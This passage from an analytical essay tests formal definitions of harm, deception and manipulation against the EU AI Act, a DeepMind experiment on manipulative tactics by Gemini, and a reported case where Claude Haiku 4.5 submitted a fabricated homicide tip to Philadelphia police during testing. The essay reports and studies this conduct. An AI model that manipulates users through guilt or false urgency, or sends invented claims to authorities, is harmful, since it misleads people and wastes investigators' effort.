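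The entry lists several possible responses. One is that manipulation never requires intent. Another is that it does require intent, so the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. Jessica Pepp and colleagues suggest that machines manipulate in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm calls their influence "manipulation-like". Other options are to adopt Klenk's account or to trace the manipulation back to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it.

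Unlike all of these, Carroll and colleagues' proposal keeps the requirement of intent but redefines intent in terms of how the system behaves. The closest philosophical idea is in the blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, which focuses on influence that is non-accidental, whether or not anyone intends it. Carroll and colleagues use intent mainly to exclude accidents, so "non-accidental" might be a clearer name for what they want to measure.

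### The EU AI Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed banning AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, pointed out that the draft left important terms undefined, and proposed identifying manipulative techniques by incentive, intent and covertness. They used the same behavioural definition of intent as Carroll and colleagues, under which a system could manipulate people "purposefully" even if no human had that purpose. Their test doesn't include harm, which the draft already made a separate condition of the ban.

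Franklin and colleagues acknowledged that guilt trips are a problem for the covertness criterion, and recommended treating covertness as a useful indicator of manipulation that sometimes fails. They also wanted the ban to cover changes in people's preferences. A system might change someone's preferences now but affect her behaviour only much later, when it would be hard to connect the two.

The final Act, which became law in 2024, doesn't define manipulative techniques and still refers to behaviour instead of preferences. Article 5 still uses the word "purposefully", which suggests that someone must mean to manipulate, but it also still covers techniques that have either the objective or the *effect* of materially distorting behaviour. One could read this as requiring the technique to be purposeful, but not the distortion.

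According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act's ban on manipulative AI applies even when no one intends to manipulate. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines fit that reading, since they forbid providers to release systems that are "reasonably likely to behave" in a prohibited way. For example, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot that may use manipulative techniques should take proportionate precautions against harm it can reasonably foresee, such as technical safeguards and controls for users. This is close to the philosophical suggestion that responsibility lies with designers who don't take enough care.

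Financial regulators had already faced the choice of whether to define manipulation by intent. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

Article 5 has no condition about incentives. It mentions techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", but lists manipulative techniques as a separate category, so its wording doesn't clearly require them to be covert. The Future of Privacy Forum still describes the ban as aimed at manipulation that people don't notice. The companion chatbot's appeal to guilt would probably be legal in any case, because an hour of lost sleep is not significant harm. That could change if months of such appeals made someone seriously ill or isolated.

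### Measuring manipulation in experiments

The Commission's guidelines exempt research on manipulative techniques before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The largest recent evaluation took place in a controlled online setting. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes nine experiments in which Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements.

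Participants rated their views from 0 to 100 and then joined one of three groups at random:

- One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Another talked to a model with the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
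- A control group read cards that presented one side of the argument.

They then rated their views again and chose whether to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The charities, investments and supplements were all fictional, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of responses from the model not told to. The 8.8% figure supports Carroll and colleagues' concern that a system may manipulate people even when its designers have given it only a goal. It would be more informative alongside the rate for human campaigners, or for a model with no persuasive goal.

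More manipulation did not reliably produce more persuasion. On public policy, both models changed people's views more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, the model instructed to manipulate was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but not at reversing their views or getting them to invest their bonus. On health, the model without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views.

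Conversations with appeals to guilt or fear were less likely to end in agreement, while those with attacks on an outside group were more likely to. These are correlations, and the model may, for example, have used guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers also didn't adjust for the number of comparisons they made.

The study comes closer to measuring harm than any of the other three features Carroll and colleagues list. It treats manipulative tactics as harmful in themselves and uses changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harmful outcomes. But a participant who changed her mind because of a good argument counts the same as one who gave in to fear. The researchers recognise this and call the measure "persuasive efficacy". They could have measured harm more closely by asking participants, after revealing the model's goal, whether they still approved of their new views.

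The study doesn't measure incentive, intent or covertness. The researchers supplied the goal themselves, so the results don't show whether training had given the models an incentive to manipulate, or whether the models planned their tactics. Both models concealed their goals, but the researchers didn't measure how much participants noticed.

Counting tactics also can't detect manipulation in Klenk's sense, which may involve only accurate facts. On Klenk's account, a model that gives people facts only because facts persuade is manipulating them. This could matter in practice, because in large experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), persuasion depended most on how much factual information a model gave, and less on its size or how well it personalised its messages.

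A short conversation also can't reveal influence that builds up over months, as it might with a recommender or a companion chatbot. The DeepMind researchers didn't test companionship but suggest it for future work. DarkBench, a 2025 test of manipulative design in language models, covers tactics that could keep users talking. But it measures only what the models write, so it can't show whether those tactics work.

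## Whether the definitions clarify the concepts or replace them

Each definition needs some information or a decision from the person applying it, and most depart from ordinary usage somewhere.

| Definition | What the user must supply | What it counts that ordinary usage does not | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm (Richens and colleagues) | A default action, a causal model, utilities and sometimes the causal paths to count | Arguably, moving a roulette player to a safer gun that happens to kill him | Harm done by the default action itself |
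| Harm (Beckers and colleagues) | A default utility, the other utilities and the variables in the model | Returning a drink coupon that later makes another guest ill | Theft of money that someone else replaces |
| Deception (Ward and colleagues) | A model of the game, with payoffs and alternative policies | Getting someone to buy an umbrella on a dry day by cutting the price | Failed attempts, and false beliefs that change nobody's behaviour |
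| Deception (Skyrms) | Payoffs, and a baseline for the sender's gain | Cooperative signals that reveal only part of the truth | Lies that cost the liar |
| Deception (Artiga and Paternotte) | The reason the behaviour exists | Keeping someone ignorant, though philosophers disagree about this | Failed attempts |
| Deception (Park and colleagues) | The outcome that the false beliefs serve | Repeating a myth from the training text, as they apply it | One-off lies |
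| Deception (Dung) | The system's goals | An honest mistake, when convincing someone of it is useful | Whether the system itself accepts the claim |
| Strategic deception (Thormann) | Evidence of belief-like and desire-like states | Little, since it follows the traditional definition closely | False claims by those who don't care about the truth |
| Deceptive statements (Tarsney) | The question at issue, and what people would think in semi-ideal conditions | Honest mistakes | Misleading silence |
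| Manipulative statements (Tarsney) | The choice at issue, and what people would endorse in semi-ideal conditions | Honest mistakes that lead to bad choices | Nagging someone into a choice she would endorse |
| Manipulation (all four of Carroll and colleagues' features) | The training incentive, a test of intent, a measure of awareness and a baseline for harm | Little, because it requires all four features | Open appeals to guilt |

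Some of these inputs are facts that someone has to discover, such as why training gave a model a certain habit. Others are choices that no experiment can settle, such as whether a patient's default should be full health or the health she is used to. Two people who apply the same definition to the same event may therefore disagree because they lack evidence or because they have made different choices.

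### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields blank.

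Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's October report on the incident, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The page did not describe the killer. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, among other things, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and not "trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal", but says its view may change.

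The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The table shows how each definition classifies the tip and an imagined version in which a detective reads it and believes a witness wrote it.

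| Definition | What happened | If a detective had believed the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Not deception | Depends on what Claude believed and intended |
| Ward and colleagues | Not deception | Deception only if Claude intended to influence the detective |
| Skyrms | Not deception | Probably not, since Claude had nothing obvious to gain |
| Artiga and Paternotte | Not deception | Depends on why training produced the behaviour |
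| Park and colleagues | Not deception | Not deception, unless the tip was part of a pattern |
| Dung | Not deception | Deception only if convincing the detective served one of Claude's goals |
| Thormann | Not deception, but possibly an attempt | Depends on Claude's internal states |
| Tarsney | Probably a deceptive statement | A deceptive statement |

Most of the verdicts in the middle column depend on the outcome rather than on Claude's behavior. These definitions require someone to end up with a false belief, and apparently nobody did. If the site had not marked the tip as spam, some of the verdicts might have been different even though Claude would have behaved the same way. Thormann's category of attempted deception avoids this problem, but it requires evidence about what was happening inside the model.

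The published evidence doesn't show that Claude tried to deceive anyone. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that Anthropic based its reading on the transcript. Claude had never stood on that street, but it may have been writing as an imaginary witness, without representing the tip as false or representing any real reader. In a different evaluation, the same model submitted forms by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. To show an attempt to deceive, a researcher would need evidence that Claude represented a reader as coming to believe the story, and that this representation helped cause the submission.

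Researchers could test for intention in Ward and colleagues' sense by rerunning the task on a copy of the page with an added sentence saying that detectives were already following up every reported sighting on that street. If Claude still submitted the tip, it probably did not submit the original one to influence their decision to follow up. If it did not submit the tip, the result would be harder to interpret, because an added sentence can change a model's behaviour in other ways. The requirement that Claude not believe the tip is easier to meet. Claude would presumably have written the same thing whether or not a witness had seen anyone, so under this definition it had no belief either way.

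Tarsney's definition can be applied without evidence about Claude's mind, but it depends on the word "tends". The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that officials did not explain why the tip went to spam. If no one read the tip, it changed no one's beliefs, but a tip like this would still tend to mislead a detective who read it.

It is also unclear what an informed detective would know. Until October, only Anthropic had the transcript. If information held by one company doesn't count as available to humanity, she might never learn that an AI system had written the tip. But she could notice that there was no description to match, and that the supposed witness wanted a reply but gave no contact details. That would make her doubtful, so the statement probably still counts as deceptive.

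The philosopher Judith Simon also drops the requirement that deception be intentional, in *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* on the Blog of the APA. One of her four types is deception about whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, which is close to what the police complained about. Her types all involve misleading someone, so the tip was not deception, but it would have been if a detective had believed it.

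Simon compares deception with discrimination. Under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects on different groups, even if nobody meant to discriminate. She argues that a similar approach to deception would make it easier to hold AI developers responsible. She accepts that this may blur the line between deceiving someone and making a mistake, and calls it a "conceptual choice".

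The Philadelphia case weakens that argument for the broader definition. The police said technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information, and criticised Anthropic's delay in detecting and reporting the tip. Both complaints can rest on negligence alone, whether or not the tip counts as deception.

### Strawson's objection and the replies

Simon describes her definition as a choice, which raises the question of whether a chosen definition is still about deception. Strawson pressed this objection against Carnap in a 1963 essay. He compared explication to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that she wishes she understood the human heart. Even an excellent textbook wouldn't tell her what she wanted to know.

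Carnap replied in the same volume that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes, but that some jobs need a more specialised tool. This is a good defence of building new concepts, but it doesn't show that a new concept can answer a question asked about the old one.

Patrick Maher thought Carnap's reply inadequate and offered a better one in *Explication Defended* (2007). He argued that reasoning with the exact concept can lead to insights about the informal one. For example, Richens and colleagues' mathematical comparison of two treatments shows that recovery rates don't determine how many people a treatment harmed. This is an insight about harm in the ordinary sense, and people can understand it without any formula.

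Some results of the formal definitions do not carry over to the ordinary concepts. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a shopkeeper can deceive a customer about the weather by cutting the price of umbrellas. Cutting a price is not in itself deceptive, so the result shows that the definition's account of belief is wrong, and we need the ordinary concept of deception to see that.

Philosophers now discuss Strawson's objection as part of conceptual engineering, the study of how to assess and improve concepts. In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen argues that people can keep talking about the same topic even when the meaning of a word changes. For example, legislators who allowed same-sex couples to marry changed who could count as married but were still making laws about marriage. Others, such as Michael Prinzing (2018), think a revised concept is continuous with the old one if it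 serves the same function.

The appeal to function helps here because the concept of deception has more than one function. People use it to warn others not to rely on what they have heard, and to accuse. Tarsney's definition suits warnings, since honest mistakes can call for them too. An accusation needs something more like Thormann's definition, which excludes such mistakes. Each definition preserves part of the ordinary concept's function, so whether it clarifies the concept or replaces it depends on why someone wants to know if an act was deceptive.

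Readers may hear an accusation when a researcher meant only to give a warning. A headline saying that an AI system "deceived" thousands of people suggests a deliberate scheme, even if the system made the same unintended error thousands of times. Tarsney reduces this risk by defining deceptive *statements*, and Thormann does so by speaking of g-beliefs. A new name shows that the concept is new, though journalists may not keep it.

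### Harms and wrongs

People often use the words "harm" and "manipulation" to criticise, and a formula that measures only a loss of welfare may leave that criticism out.

Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, argue that researchers should separate harms from wrongs. They found that most articles on algorithmic harm don't define harm, and that the rest usually follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined it as a setback to someone's interests. To wrong someone is to treat her unjustly. If an automated system correctly selects an employee for a justified layoff, it harms her without wronging her.

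In their example of a wrong that may not be a harm, a hiring system at company A rejects a qualified woman because she belongs to a protected group. She gladly accepts a job at company B, and would have turned down an offer from company A anyway. Company A has wronged her but not necessarily harmed her.

The formulas for harm give the same verdicts. Suppose her utility at company B is 1. If the default action is for A to offer her a job, she refuses it and her utility is still 1, so Richens and colleagues' measure of harm is

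$$\max\{0,\,1-1\}=0$$

If the default is to keep the other employee and the layoff reduces her utility from 1 to 0.4, the harm is 0.6. Beckers and colleagues' definition agrees in both cases if the default utility is the utility of having a good job.

A harm penalty would therefore count against the justified layoff but not against the discrimination, however large $\lambda$ was. Diberardino and colleagues recommend that developers not build a system if they can reasonably expect it to wrong people. When trade-offs are unavoidable, they say, developers should first avoid harms that are also wrongs, and then systematic harms that they can foresee. A formula that measures only harm is naturally suited only to the last task, avoiding foreseeable systematic harms.

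Diberardino and colleagues criticise other researchers for conflating harms and wrongs by defining harm as a *wrongful* setback to interests. But Feinberg used the word in this narrower sense when he asked which harms the criminal law may prohibit. Ordinary usage includes both the narrower and the broader sense, and a neutral formula can match only one of them. This is a reason to state which sense the formula is meant to match, and to test for wrongs separately.

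They also argue, against Johansson and Risberg, that harm depends on context. An AI system that diagnoses patients without explaining its results may not harm most people, but it may seriously harm a patient who has suffered discrimination in health care, if the lack of explanation leads her to stop following medical advice. The example shows that the same act can affect people differently, which a formula can allow for by giving this patient a different outcome or utility. But the example doesn't show that the meaning of "harm" changes with the conversation, which is what Johansson and Risberg deny.

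The police tip may be another wrong that did little or no harm. Anthropic said the incidents in its report had minimal real-world impact. The police replied that their safeguards had limited the damage, but that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to have presented invented information as coming from a witness. Both could be right, because Anthropic was describing the effects and the police were objecting to the conduct.

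Philosophers have had a similar argument about manipulation. In 2014, Allen Wood recommended using the word in a sense that doesn't already imply wrongdoing, so that people who condemn an act have to point to the facts that make it bad. But a definition with no moral content can cover too much, as Carroll and colleagues' example of the maths exercises shows.

### What explicit parameters can show

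Stating the inputs can help people identify what they disagree about. Suppose the laid-off employee says the system harmed her and the company denies it. They may agree about what happened and about how well off she would have been in each case. If her default is keeping the job, the harm is 0.6. If the company's default is whatever a fair review would have decided, and that review would also have laid her off, the harm is 0. They can stop arguing about the software and discuss whether she had a claim to the job or only to a fair review.

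This works only if both sides accept the same formula. Richens et al. and Beckers et al. compare treatment 1 with different things, so they disagree about whether it harms anyone. Changing a number in either formula wouldn't settle which kind of comparison people mean by "harm".

### Experiments on ordinary judgement

The evidence about ordinary usage has mostly been the judgments of philosophers and computer scientists. Experiments with other people support some of those judgments and complicate others.

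In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), Markus Kneer tested one common reason for avoiding mental terms by comparing how people judged a human and a robot that made deceptive statements. Participants were willing to attribute an intention to deceive to the robot. They were as willing to say that the robot had lied as that the human had, and they blamed the two to a similar extent.

In a related experiment with 513 people, Kneer and Michael Stuart described a human, a group or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants attributed similar mental states to all three. They could choose wording that made the robot's knowledge merely metaphorical, but they generally did not.

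These results suggest that a definition of deception can refer to beliefs and intentions and still match how people talk about machines. They don't show that machines have beliefs or intentions. The writer of a short story can also tell readers what the robot knew, whereas Claude's transcript may not show what Claude knew.

A 1981 study by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay supports Thormann's decision to make the deceiver's own view of the claim central. They asked 67 people to judge whether characters in eight stories had lied. The speaker's belief that the statement was false mattered most, then the intention to deceive, then whether the statement really was false. Participants also treated some cases as clearer lies than others, whereas most of the AI definitions don't allow for degrees. The study was about lying, however, and people may be more willing to call an unintended effect deceptive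 than to call it a lie.

Joshua Knobe's best-known experiment, published in 2003, is harder to reconcile with the formal definitions of intention. He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme to make money. The chairman knows it will also affect the environment but says he doesn't care. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally. When the programme helped the environment, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally.

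Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the chairman doesn't intend the environmental effect in either case, because he would approve the programme for profit even if that effect were guaranteed. One reply is that people can do something intentionally without intending it. But Ward and colleagues define deception in terms of what an agent "intentionally causes", so the result matters for their definition. If a chatbot misleads users as a known side effect of pleasing them, many people might say that it misled them intentionally, while their definition implies that it didn't.

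Moral judgments also affect what people count as a cause. In a 2008 experiment by Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk. Assistants are allowed to take pens and professors aren't. Later the receptionist needs a pen and none are left. Participants tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant had.

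The professor and the assistant each took a pen. If the receptionist would have had one had either of them not done so, both acts pass the but-for test. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, both people therefore harmed her, provided that going without a pen is below her default. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock have proposed adding information about what is normal to causal models, which could distinguish the professor's act from the assistant's. But if what is normal includes what people are allowed to do, the modeller has to supply social rules before using the model to determine who caused the harm.
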